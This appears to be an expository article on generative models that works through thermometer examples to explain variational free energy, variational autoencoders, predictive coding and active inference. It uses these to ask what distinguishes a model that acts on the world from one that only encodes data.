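# Generative Models That Act and Generative Models That Only Encode Data

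## Generative models, latent variables and what counts as acting

A generative model is a probability model of how observations arise, usually from unobserved causes. Machine-learning researchers fit such models to images, sound and text. In neuroscience, the theory of active inference holds that brains have them too, and that perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity, variational free energy. The variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and other data, minimises the same quantity. An animal, or a robot built on active inference, changes what it will sense next by moving, whereas an autoencoder does not change the data it is trained on. The shared mathematics does not explain this difference, so the explanation has to come from what the model represents, whether its outputs come back to it as inputs, and what selects one output over another.

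"Generative" has a wider meaning here than in "generative AI". In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) count a meteorologist's equations for the weather as generative modelling, because the equations describe a process that could produce the data. They contrast this with discriminative modelling, which learns only a map from the observation to the answer, such as from the pixels of a photograph to the label "cat", and does not model how the pixels arose. With plenty of data, a discriminative model typically makes fewer errors at its one task than a generative model that is wrong, and Kingma and Welling concede that generative models are almost always wrong to some degree.

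### A room and a thermometer

Take a room that is either warm or cold, and a thermometer so crude that its dial shows only "high" or "low". Someone in another building can read the dial but cannot feel the room. Write $z$ for the state of the room and $x$ for the reading. A generative model of this set-up is a joint probability over both, in two factors:

$$p(x, z) = p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

The first factor, the prior, gives the probability of each state before anyone looks at the dial. Suppose the room is cold one day in five, so $p(\text{cold}) = 0.2$. The second factor, the likelihood, gives the probability of each reading in each state. Suppose the thermometer is right nine times in ten, so $p(\text{low} \mid \text{cold}) = 0.9$ and $p(\text{low} \mid \text{warm}) = 0.1$. To generate a made-up reading, draw a state from the prior and then draw a reading given that state. *How Generative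 Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) points out that generation needs only these two draws.

The state $z$ is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model uses to explain the data. *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022) gives the usual reason for using one, that a few hidden causes can explain many observed variables. For example, "cold" explains the dial, the frost on the window and the jumper on the chair. Latent variables can therefore also serve as a compressed version of the data.

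The probability of a low reading, whatever the state of the room, is the sum over both states: $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. With that number in hand the model can run backwards, from the reading to the room. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each state once the reading is known:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}$$

For a low reading, the posterior probability of "cold" is $0.18 / 0.26$, or about 0.69. This is well below the thermometer's reliability of 0.9 because warm days are four times as common as cold ones and some of them produce a false low reading. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, call the two uses of a model its generative direction (from hidden state to observation) and its inferential direction (from observation to hidden state). The sum in the denominator is easy to compute with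 two states. With many continuous latent variables and a neural network between them and the data, nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution $q(z)$, called the approximate posterior.

Two more quantities recur throughout the subject. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation:

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

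A low reading has a surprise of $-\ln 0.26$, or about 1.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a high reading has a surprise of about 0.30 nats. Surprise in this sense depends on both the model and the reading, and has nothing to do with feeling startled. If the prior changes so that the room is cold four days in five, the same low reading has a surprise of only 0.30 nats.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

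$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. An observer who never looks at the dial keeps 0.2 as the probability of "cold" after a low reading, and the divergence of that belief from the correct posterior is about 0.52 nats. For a second observer, who calculates the posterior and rounds it to 0.7, the divergence is roughly 0.0001 nats. Swapping $q$ and $p$ for the first observer gives 0.57 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Variational free energy is surprise plus a divergence of this kind.

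### The model and the process behind the data

The arithmetic above would be the same if the room did not exist. The generative process is the real mechanism that moves the dial, including the radiator, the draughty window and the ageing sensor. The model is a description of that process, and may be a poor one. Kingma and Welling write $p^*(x)$ for the unknown true distribution of the data and $p_\theta(x)$ for the model. Learning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the two distributions roughly match.

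A generative model can match the observations without matching what produces them. Pezzulo and colleagues stress that the hidden states in a model need not resemble the hidden variables in the world; one set may be categories and the other continuous quantities. For example, the temperature in a real room differs slightly from corner to corner, but a model that represents it with only two categories may still predict the dial reading well.

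The literature does not always use the term "generative process" in the same way. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) rightly warns that in work on free energy, the term usually refers to the equations a scientist wrote for the surroundings in a simulation, which are another part of the scientific model rather than the real system being modelled. In what follows, "generative process" means the real mechanism, and in a simulation the simulated surroundings stand in for it.

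Now connect the thermometer to a heater. Time matters from here on, so let $s_t$ be the actual state of the world at step $t$. The world in that state produces an observation $x_t$. The system uses $x_t$ to update its estimate of the latent variable $z_t$, and outputs an action $a_t$. The next state of the world depends on the last state and on the action, and produces the next observation:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p^*(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

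The cycle then repeats. The starred terms describe the process itself. A model that covers the loop needs its own transition model, for how actions change states, and its own likelihood, for which observations each state produces. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes the process and the model as a pair of partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard formalism for decisions under incomplete information. The tables of numbers in the agent's model approximate the true maps in the environment. The agent never observes $s_t$ directly. In *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023), which simulates a rodent in a maze, the agent can act and observe the outcomes.

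A policy is the rule that determines the action, such as "turn towards the warmer side". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a policy out of decision rules, each of which maps the information available at a decision to a choice. Papers on active inference, including the one by Pezzulo and colleagues, often use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of actions, such as "left, left, right". Here the word means a rule unless otherwise stated.

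The standard set-up for a variational autoencoder excludes this loop by assumption. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the method, starts from a dataset of independent samples from one distribution. Kingma and Welling explain that the data are therefore distinct measurements of the same unchanging system. In such a system, nothing the network outputs can alter the next data point, and the equations contain no $a_t$.

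### Why having effects is too weak a test

Almost anything would count as acting if a model acts whenever its output affects the world. Even a printed weather forecast would count, because it leads people to take umbrellas. The test can also be empty by definition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper of cybernetics, defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, so every output has an effect. Requiring a mapping from inputs to outputs is also too broad. *Agents and Devices* (2018) defines this mapping as a function from the history of inputs and outputs to a probability distribution over the next output, which describes any input-output device. Jeff Beck remarks in an interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), that a rock has such a mapping too.

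It is more useful to keep four conditions apart:

1. The outputs have effects outside the system.
2. Those effects return to the system as input.
3. Some process has selected the outputs for their effects. Training can do this, and so can a designer or evolution.
4. The system predicts the effects of alternative outputs before it chooses among them. This is planning.

The weather forecast meets the first condition but not the second, because the umbrellas people carry in response don't affect tomorrow's pressure readings. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker meets the first two conditions. Its output comes back as input, but nobody chose the resulting howl for its effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues would class the howl as positive feedback, which adds to the input signal without correcting anything. In their account, purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, where the remaining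 distance from a goal restrains the output.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the third condition with two cases. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very effectively, but by accident, since the rock would stay the same if the pipe were widened. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it. So one can look for selection by changing how the outputs affect the world and seeing whether the outputs change.

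It is hard to decide over what period to judge whether a system is an agent. If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore deny that the thermostat is an agent on its own, but count the thermostat together with the process that created it as one. They say the same of most systems from reinforcement learning (training by reward), because the training process adapts to a changed world and the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally does not. The third condition above is looser than their definition, since it requires only that selection took place, and the selection may have ended before the system was switched on.

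The conditions also don't have to be met in order. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake striking at a frog, a movement too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Selection has clearly shaped the strike for its effect, yet nothing returns as input during the strike, although it does over a day of hunting.

Their examples also help with the fourth condition. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, with no sign that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call predictive. But the cat in their example extrapolates the path of the mouse, which is not a consequence of the cat's own action. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must also predict the path of the stone, which is a consequence of the throw. Planning requires predicting the consequences of more than one possible action in order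 to compare them.

### The status of the four conditions

These conditions are a working distinction, as there is no established taxonomy. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that many classifications other than their own were available, and recent definitions still differ. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) would require a measurable impact on the environment, goals that the system pursues through multi-step planning, and an awareness of state that persists between interactions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets three conditions for "functional agency", one of which is the capacity to specify actions towards a given objective using information from the environment. A thermostat fails the first definition because it does not plan, but it appears to satisfy that one condition of the second. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for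 Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties, including persistence over long periods and deciding when to act without waiting for a request.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to all such lists. It starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior choice that the observer could have made differently. Goals are the clearest case, because one can describe a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The paper describes its argument as philosophical and offers no formal proof.

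The objection does apply to the second condition. Warm air returns as input to a thermostat considered alone, but it never leaves the system if the system is the whole heated house. We should therefore specify the system before applying the conditions. The third condition is less vulnerable because it concerns a history of selection, and there is evidence about whether an engineer adjusted a switch for its effect on a room, however we describe the switch.

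If we draw the boundary around the device or program itself, an image autoencoder meets at most the first condition. People may look at its reconstructions, but training scored these on their likeness to the originals, and no reconstruction changed the next photograph. A thermostat meets the first three conditions. Its switching warms the room, the warmth reaches its sensor, and its designer arranged the switching for that purpose, but it does not compare possible futures. A chess program that searches ahead meets all four. Its moves change the board, it receives the changed board after the opponent's reply, its makers selected its way of playing for its ability to win, and it works out where alternative moves would lead before making each move.

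## The variational autoencoder and variational free energy

A variational autoencoder for images and a robot built on active inference differ widely on the four conditions, but both work by minimizing the same quantity, variational free energy. This quantity comes from variational inference, which approximates the posterior by choosing a family of simple distributions $q(z)$, such as Gaussians, and adjusting $q$ until it is as close to the posterior as the family allows.

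The obvious measure of closeness is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. But the posterior is part of that formula, so, as *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025) points out, following its gradient would require the very thing we can't compute. The way round this is to minimise something else:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(z) - \ln p(x, z)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over values of $z$ drawn from $q$. We chose $q$ ourselves, and $p(x,z)$ is the prior times the likelihood, which is easy to evaluate for any particular pair of $x$ and $z$. The expression does not include $p(x)$, which is hard to compute.

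### Two readings of the formula

The joint probability factors in two ways, and each gives a different view of $F$. First write it as $p(z \mid x)\,p(x)$. Then $\ln p(x)$ comes out of the average, because it does not depend on $z$:

$$F = \underbrace{-\ln p(x)}_{\text{surprise}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

A divergence is never negative, so $F$ is never below the surprise. The surprise is constant for a given observation and model, so any change to $q$ that lowers $F$ lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, without requiring the value of either the posterior or the divergence.

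Now write the joint as $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ instead:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(x \mid z)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is how far the belief $q$ has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the latent values that are probable under $q$ account for the observation.

Two divergences are easy to confuse here. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls the divergence of $q$ from the posterior the "inference KL" and its divergence from the prior the "prior KL", or coding rate. The inference KL is pure error and is zero when $q$ equals the posterior. The prior KL usually should not be zero, because an informative observation should change one's beliefs.

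Machine learning mostly uses $F$ with its sign reversed. Statisticians call $p(x)$ the evidence, and since $-F \le \ln p(x)$, the negative of $F$ is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising $F$. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) notes that theoretical neuroscientists call the negative ELBO variational free energy. The equivalence holds by definition, so there is no empirical claim to test.

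### A warm reading

A second room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and its thermometer shows either "warm" or "cold". The thermometer reads "warm" with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. The thermometer now reads "warm".

The probability of this reading is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, so the surprise is $-\ln 0.55$, or 0.598 nats. The exact posterior probability that the room is warm is $0.45/0.55$, or 0.818. An observer who has not yet updated still has $q(\text{warm}) = 0.5$, for which

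$$F = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.45} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.10} = 0.857$$

This free energy exceeds the surprise by 0.260 nats, which is the divergence of the observer's belief from the posterior. The table compares this observer with one whose belief matches the posterior and one who treats a single explanation as certain.

| $q(\text{warm})$ | Complexity | Accuracy | $F$ | Gap above surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
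| 0.5 | 0 | −0.857 | 0.857 | 0.260 |
| 0.818 | 0.219 | −0.379 | 0.598 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 | 0.201 |

Certainty gives the best accuracy of the three, but it increases complexity by more than it improves accuracy. At 0.818 the gap is zero and $F$ equals the surprise.

No change to $q$ can take $F$ below 0.598 for this reading, so lowering it further requires changing the model. Raising the prior for warm to 0.8, for example, reduces the surprise of a warm reading to 0.274 nats but increases the surprise of a cold reading from 0.799 to 1.427. Whether this improves the model depends on how often each reading occurs in the data, so learning lowers the average of $F$ over many observations rather than its value for one.

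### One training step

A variational autoencoder has two neural networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs the approximate posterior, now written $q(z \mid x)$ because it depends on the image. The decoder takes a value of $z$ and outputs the likelihood $p(x \mid z)$. In the example in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the prior for each latent variable is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each variable. Suppose the images are handwritten digits in pure black and white. A training step goes as follows.

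1. Draw a batch of images at random from the dataset.
2. Run the encoder on each image. For one image and one latent variable, say it outputs $\mu = 1.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.
3. Draw a random number $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = -0.4$, then $z = 1.0$.
4. Run the decoder on $z$. It outputs, for each pixel, a probability that the pixel is white.
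5. Compute the reconstruction term, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the actual pixels. A white pixel adds 0.105 nats if the decoder gave white a probability of 0.9, and 1.609 nats if it gave 0.2.
6. Compute the KL term, which for Gaussians has an exact formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. The latent variable in step 2 adds 1.04 nats.
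7. Add the two terms, compute the gradient of the total with respect to the weights of both networks, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

The KL term is the complexity, and the reconstruction term estimates the negative accuracy from one sample of $z$. Their sum therefore estimates $F$, and the loss of a variational autoencoder is variational free energy averaged over the dataset.

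The two terms conflict. The KL term is zero when the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, but then $z$ carries no information about the image, so the decoder's output cannot depend on which image was encoded. Good reconstruction requires clearly different codes for different images, which moves $\mu$ away from 0 and makes $\sigma$ small. Designers of earlier autoencoders also added penalties to the reconstruction error, but they had to tune the penalties' weights. In a variational autoencoder, the bound determines both the penalty and its weight.

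Step 3 is the "reparameterisation trick". The gradient measures how the loss would change if the encoder's outputs were slightly different. Drawing $z$ directly from $q$ would break the chain of derivatives between the decoder and the encoder. The trick moves the randomness into $\epsilon$, so that $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with derivatives 1 and $\epsilon$. The chain rule can then carry the gradient back through the decoder into the encoder. A more general estimator works without the trick, but *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* rejects it as impractical here because its estimates vary too much from sample to sample. With the trick, one sample per image was enough as long as the batches were large, around 100 images.

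Kingma and Welling tested the method on handwritten digits and on photographs of a face. They compared it with the wake-sleep algorithm, the only other online method that they knew of for the same general class of models. Wake-sleep also has a recognition network but trains it on a separate objective. The variational autoencoder learned considerably faster and reached a better bound in every experiment. Superfluous latent variables did not cause overfitting, which Kingma and Welling attributed to the KL term.

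### Where the shared formula came from

Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that perception is unconscious inference. *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) illustrates the idea with two overlapping shapes, which we see as one object in front of another rather than as an object with a piece missing. Helmholtz also introduced the concept of free energy in thermodynamics. Gottwald and Braun (2020) write in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* that he never connected the two ideas, and they credit the connection to Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel, whose 1995 Helmholtz machine is a neural network that learns by minimising variational free energy. Its bottom-up pathway infers hidden causes from inputs, and its top-down pathway generates simulated inputs from hidden causes.

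Statisticians had long used the expectation-maximisation algorithm to fit models with unobserved variables. It alternates between computing the posterior over those variables under the current parameters and adjusting the parameters using that posterior. In a 1993 manuscript, published in 1998, Neal and Hinton showed that both steps improve the same function, $-F$, the first by changing $q$ and the second by changing the parameters. Neither step therefore has to be completed before the other begins. This matters for autoencoders because the encoder and decoder can be trained together while both are still inaccurate.

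Hinton and Zemel used this result to train an autoencoder on free energy in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (2001), which first appeared in 1994, nearly twenty years before Kingma and Welling's work. They imagined a sender who must transmit images to a receiver in as few bits as possible. For each image, the sender transmits a code and the corrections the receiver needs to turn the rough reconstruction into the exact image. The total message length, after a deduction explained below, is $F$ measured in bits.

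The test data were 200 small images of smooth curves, each determined by the heights of five control points. A network with four groups of six hidden units, which picked one unit from each group, needed about 25 bits to describe a new image, 7 for the code and 18 for the corrections. When all 24 units competed in a single group, the code took 4 bits and the corrections took 36.

They also noticed a side effect of using a simple $q$. The penalty for a poor fit to the posterior affects both the generative and the recognition weights, so learning favours models whose true posterior has that simple form. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) makes the general point that optimising free energy does not guarantee the best value of either part. A lower $F$ can mean a better model of the data, or only a model that is easier to invert.

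*A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) proposed that the brain minimises free energy on two time scales. Perception minimises it for the present stimulus by finding the most likely cause. Learning changes the strength of connections between neurons to minimise average free energy over all the stimuli encountered. Gottwald and Braun trace this proposal back to the Helmholtz machine and describe how it later grew into active inference. The variational autoencoder and active inference have the same formula because both traditions inherited it rather than reaching it independently, so the match is not evidence that brains work like autoencoders.

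### Energy, free energy and heat

Hinton and Zemel call the total cost of sending an image by a particular code the energy of that code. In the notation used here it is $E(z) = -\ln p(x,z)$, and free energy becomes

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[E(z)] - H(q)$$

where $H(q) = -\sum_z q(z)\ln q(z)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is. For the warm reading, the energy of "warm" is 0.799 nats and the energy of "cold" is 2.303.

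Energy-based models also assign low energy to plausible configurations and high energy to implausible ones, though their energies need not come from probabilities that already sum to one. Free energy is defined for a distribution over configurations rather than for a single configuration. Minimising energy alone would put all the weight on "warm", whose energy is 0.799. The exact posterior has a higher average energy, 1.072, because it puts some weight on "cold", but subtracting its entropy, 0.474, brings $F$ down to 0.598.

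Why should a sender get credit for being undecided? Suppose two codes for an image are equally cheap. Hinton and Zemel observe that the sender can let the choice between them carry one bit of some other message that she has to send anyway. The receiver, once he has reconstructed the image and worked out which codes were possible, can read that bit off the choice she made. The entropy is the average number of bits refunded in this way, and the best probabilities for choosing codes are

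$$q(z) = \frac{e^{-E(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{-E(z')}}$$

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution. For the thermometer it gives $0.45/(0.45+0.10)$, or 0.818, which is the posterior again.

Variational free energy resembles thermodynamic free energy in the form of its equation. Thermodynamic free energy is $E - TS$, where $E$ is energy, $T$ is temperature and $S$ is entropy, and it measures the most work that a system at constant temperature and volume can deliver. Gottwald and Braun give the example of molecules in a box. If the molecules all move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if the same kinetic energy is spread over random motion, not all of it can become work. In the variational version, the "energy" is a negative log probability and the "temperature" is 1, so a computer can lower variational free energy while giving off any amount of heat.

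Friston's 2005 abstract describes the brain's free energy "as defined in statistical physics", which can lead readers to confuse variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) explicitly warns against confusing the two, and Gottwald and Braun agree that the name "free energy" is based on a similarity of form.

### One pass or many

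The formula does not specify how to find a good $q$. A variational autoencoder uses amortised inference. Training fits a single encoder to the whole dataset, and inference for each new image then takes one pass through the network. It is called amortised because most of the computation is done in advance, during training. The alternative is to start afresh with each input and improve $q$ step by step.

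Predictive coding, a family of models of perception in the brain, takes the second route. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) derives it from $F$ by choosing Gaussian forms for the model, splitting $F$ into energy and entropy, setting the entropy aside, and following the gradient of the energy. Suppose a thermometer shows degrees, the model expects the room to be at 18, and the reading is 22. If the prior and the likelihood both have a variance of 1, then, up to a constant, the quantity to minimise is

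$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z - 18)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(22 - z)^2$$

The two brackets are prediction errors, one between the estimate and the prior and the other between the estimate and the reading. If the estimate starts at $z = 18$ and each step moves it against the gradient by a quarter of the gradient's size, it goes to 19, 19.5, 19.75, and eventually settles at 20. Friston interprets the brain's short-lived electrical responses to a stimulus as prediction error of this kind, which fades as the estimate settles. In artificial versions such as those in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026), the network adjusts its weights only after this inference phase finishes.

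An encoder trained on many such readings would learn the rule $z = (18 + x)/2$ and output 20 at once, along with a spread around 20. *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) points out that predictive coding in its basic form looks for the single most probable value of the latent variable, while a variational autoencoder fits a distribution.

An encoder can do badly on an input unlike anything in its training data, and it goes out of date if the model changes. Iteration treats each input individually but is slow. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026), which combines the two methods, identifies the repeated optimisation for every input as the main bottleneck in sparse coding, a related technique.

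*Brain-like Variational Inference* treats variational autoencoders, sparse coding and predictive coding as versions of the same minimisation under different assumptions about the distributions. The choice of method does not determine whether a model acts or only encodes data. A robot can use an amortised encoder, and predictive coding can run on a folder of photographs.

### Datasets, streams and the meaning of the latent variables

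A difference that looks more promising is where the data come from. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* assumes a fixed dataset, but only "for simplicity", and mentions that the method also applies to streaming data. For a robot, *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) gives a version of $F$ at each time step, which is an upper bound on

$$-\ln p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1},\, a_{1:t-1})$$

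This is the surprise of the latest observation, given all earlier observations and actions. Actions now appear in the formula, but only as past events on which the probability is conditioned. The bound measures how well the model accounts for what the robot senses after it acts. A computer could calculate the same number from a recording of the robot's camera images and motor commands, without moving anything. So when data arrives as a stream, a model's outputs can affect its later inputs, but the loss does not create that connection.

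The latent variables also represent different things. In Friston's account they represent the causes of sensory input, such as the objects in view, while a variational autoencoder learns whatever variables help to reconstruct the data. The fit to the data does not determine which directions in the latent space these variables lie along. If we rotate the space and change the decoder to undo the rotation, every image keeps the same probability, because the standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction. Learned codes can still correspond to real causes. In Hinton and Zemel's experiment, each group of hidden units came to represent the height of the curve between two neighbouring control points, although the training data contained only pixels.

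A modeller can also name the latent variables in advance. Gottwald and Braun describe a farmer who infers soil quality from crop yields, using a model that also includes fertiliser as a variable. One latent variable in that model represents soil quality because the modeller defined it that way. Fertilising is an action the farmer takes, but it enters the definition of $F$ like any other variable in a joint distribution.

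Gottwald and Braun compare saying that $q$ minimises variational free energy to saying that a number minimises a squared error. What each statement means depends on what the error is measured against, and other error measures would have the same minimum. Knowing only that two systems minimise free energy is therefore about as informative as knowing only that two systems minimise squared error, which is true of both a line fitted to a scatter plot and a controller that keeps a drone level.

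Such systems differ in which quantities they can change. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* lists two that an organism or artificial agent can adjust to lower $F$, the latent state and the model's parameters. A variational autoencoder adjusts both through its two networks, while the image $x$ stays fixed during each training step. In active inference, the system can also change $x$ by moving. This ability comes from the system's connection to the world, since $F = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(z) - \ln p(x,z)]$ has no term for an action.

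## How action can lower free energy

Once a system's outputs affect what it observes next, it can lower $F$ by changing the observation $x$ as well as the belief $q$. In their textbook on the theory, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe two ways to close a gap between model and world: changing one's mind to fit the world and changing the world to fit the model. Lundh (2026) quotes them in a review that shares the book's title, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

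### Heating the room

As before, the thermometer reads "warm" with probability 0.9 in a warm room and 0.2 in a cold one. In this example, the model's prior for a warm room is 0.9, and no experience can change it. The thermometer reads "cold".

The model gives a "cold" reading a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.17$, so its surprise is 1.772 nats. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a warm room from 0.9 to $0.09/0.17$, or 0.529. With this updated belief, $F$ equals the surprise, which is the lowest value $F can take for that reading. A heater then runs until the thermometer reads "warm". The model gives that reading a probability of 0.83, so its surprise is only 0.186 nats.

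| Reading | $q(\text{warm})$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.9 | 2.095 |
| cold | 0.529 | 1.772 |
| warm | 0.529 | 1.261 |
| warm | 0.976 | 0.186 |

From one row to the next, the belief changes, then the reading, then the belief again. Changing the reading affects free energy only through the accuracy term, because complexity compares the belief with the prior and doesn't contain $x$. This is why *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes action as raising accuracy.

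Suppose the heater stays off and a lamp warms the thermometer instead. The reading goes to "warm", the belief goes to 0.976 and $F$ goes to 0.186, as before, but the room stays cold. The objective scores observations under a model that has no variable for the lamp. A designer who wants a warm room must therefore ensure that heating the room is the only practical way to change the reading.

A warm reading doesn't always lower $F$ straight away. Changing the reading from cold to warm while the belief stays at $q$ changes the accuracy by

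$$q \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - (1-q)\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 2.197\,q - 1.386\,(1-q)$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.387. With the prior of 0.9, the belief after a cold reading is 0.529, so a warm reading helps. With an even prior, the belief after a cold reading drops to 0.111. The system is then fairly sure that the room is cold, and a warm reading would at first raise $F$ from 0.799 to 1.787. For action to follow from falling free energy, the belief has to hold out to some extent against the evidence.

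### Priors that work as preferences

The prior of 0.9 may be quite wrong about how often the room is warm. Suppose the room is warm only one day in five without heating. A model that learned from this record would end up with a prior of 0.2, which gives a cold reading a surprise of 0.416 and a warm one 1.079. A heater controlled by this model would stay off. Learning also lowers $F$, but it can remove the reason to act, so the prior has to stay fixed to work like a thermostat's set point.

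Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, who are proponents of the theory, accept this. In passages quoted by Lundh, they write that an agent's model can't simply mimic the dynamics of the outside world. It must also specify the conditions the agent needs to exist, such as water for a fish or a narrow range of body temperature for a human. The agent then has what they call an implicit "optimism bias", because its model gives high probability to the states it needs. They say that a good fit between model and world is partly descriptive, because the model accounts for the agent's sensations, and partly prescriptive, because the agent obtains the sensations that are probable under the model.

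The minimum of $F$ therefore depends on whether the prior encodes a preference. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives the example of a laboratory task in which people judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. They have no stake in the direction, so the best attainable fit is just an accurate belief. For an animal with needs, the best fit includes getting what the prior favours. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, go further and argue that generative models in active inference are control systems, not maps inside the head whose structure resembles the world. The heater example partly supports this, since a prior of 0.9 is a bad map of an unheated room but a good setting for a controller. However, the likelihood does have to resemble what it models, because the system would misjudge the room from its readings if the figures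 of 0.9 and 0.2 were badly wrong.

In active inference, the brain turns a prior into a movement by sending predictions of what the sensors in muscles and joints are about to report. On a common view, it sends commands to the muscles instead. Someone reaching for a cup predicts the signals that would come from a hand closing round it. The hand is still on the table, so the signals don't match, and reflexes contract the muscles until they do. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that the prediction "my hand grasps the cup" brings about the grasp. They compare this with driving at a steady speed, where the driver keeps the speedometer reading constant by varying the pressure on the pedal with the wind and the slope.

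### Active states and the Markov blanket

To describe in general which systems can do this, Friston and colleagues divide the world into four sets of states. External states belong to the surroundings and internal states belong to the system, with sensory and active states between them. External states directly influence sensory states but not active states, while internal states directly influence active states but not sensory states. For a thermostat, the external state is the room's temperature, the sensory state is the position of the metal coil, the internal state is the condition of the control circuit, and the active state is the heater switch.

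The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the internal states statistically independent of the external states. Someone who has the full record of the coil and the switch learns nothing more about the room by inspecting the circuit. The blanket is a pattern of statistical dependence and need not be a physical boundary, though in a single cell the membrane can supply the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it can supply the active states.

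Friston and colleagues call any system with such a partition a particle if its most likely internal path corresponds to a probability distribution over external paths. They sort particles by their active states.

An inert particle has no active states, but its internal states can track its surroundings. The equations that describe those internal states amount to a Bayesian filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Friston and colleagues tie the evidence lower bound to this case, and an image autoencoder in training fits the description. An outside observer could not tell whether an inert particle was inferring anything, because its internal states do not affect its surroundings. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example.

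An active particle has active states, so what happens inside it can alter what it senses. Friston and colleagues call the particle conservative if random disturbances to its own states are small enough to ignore. The internal and active states of a conservative particle both follow paths that reduce $F$, which Friston and colleagues compare to how a thermostat or noise-cancelling headphones work.

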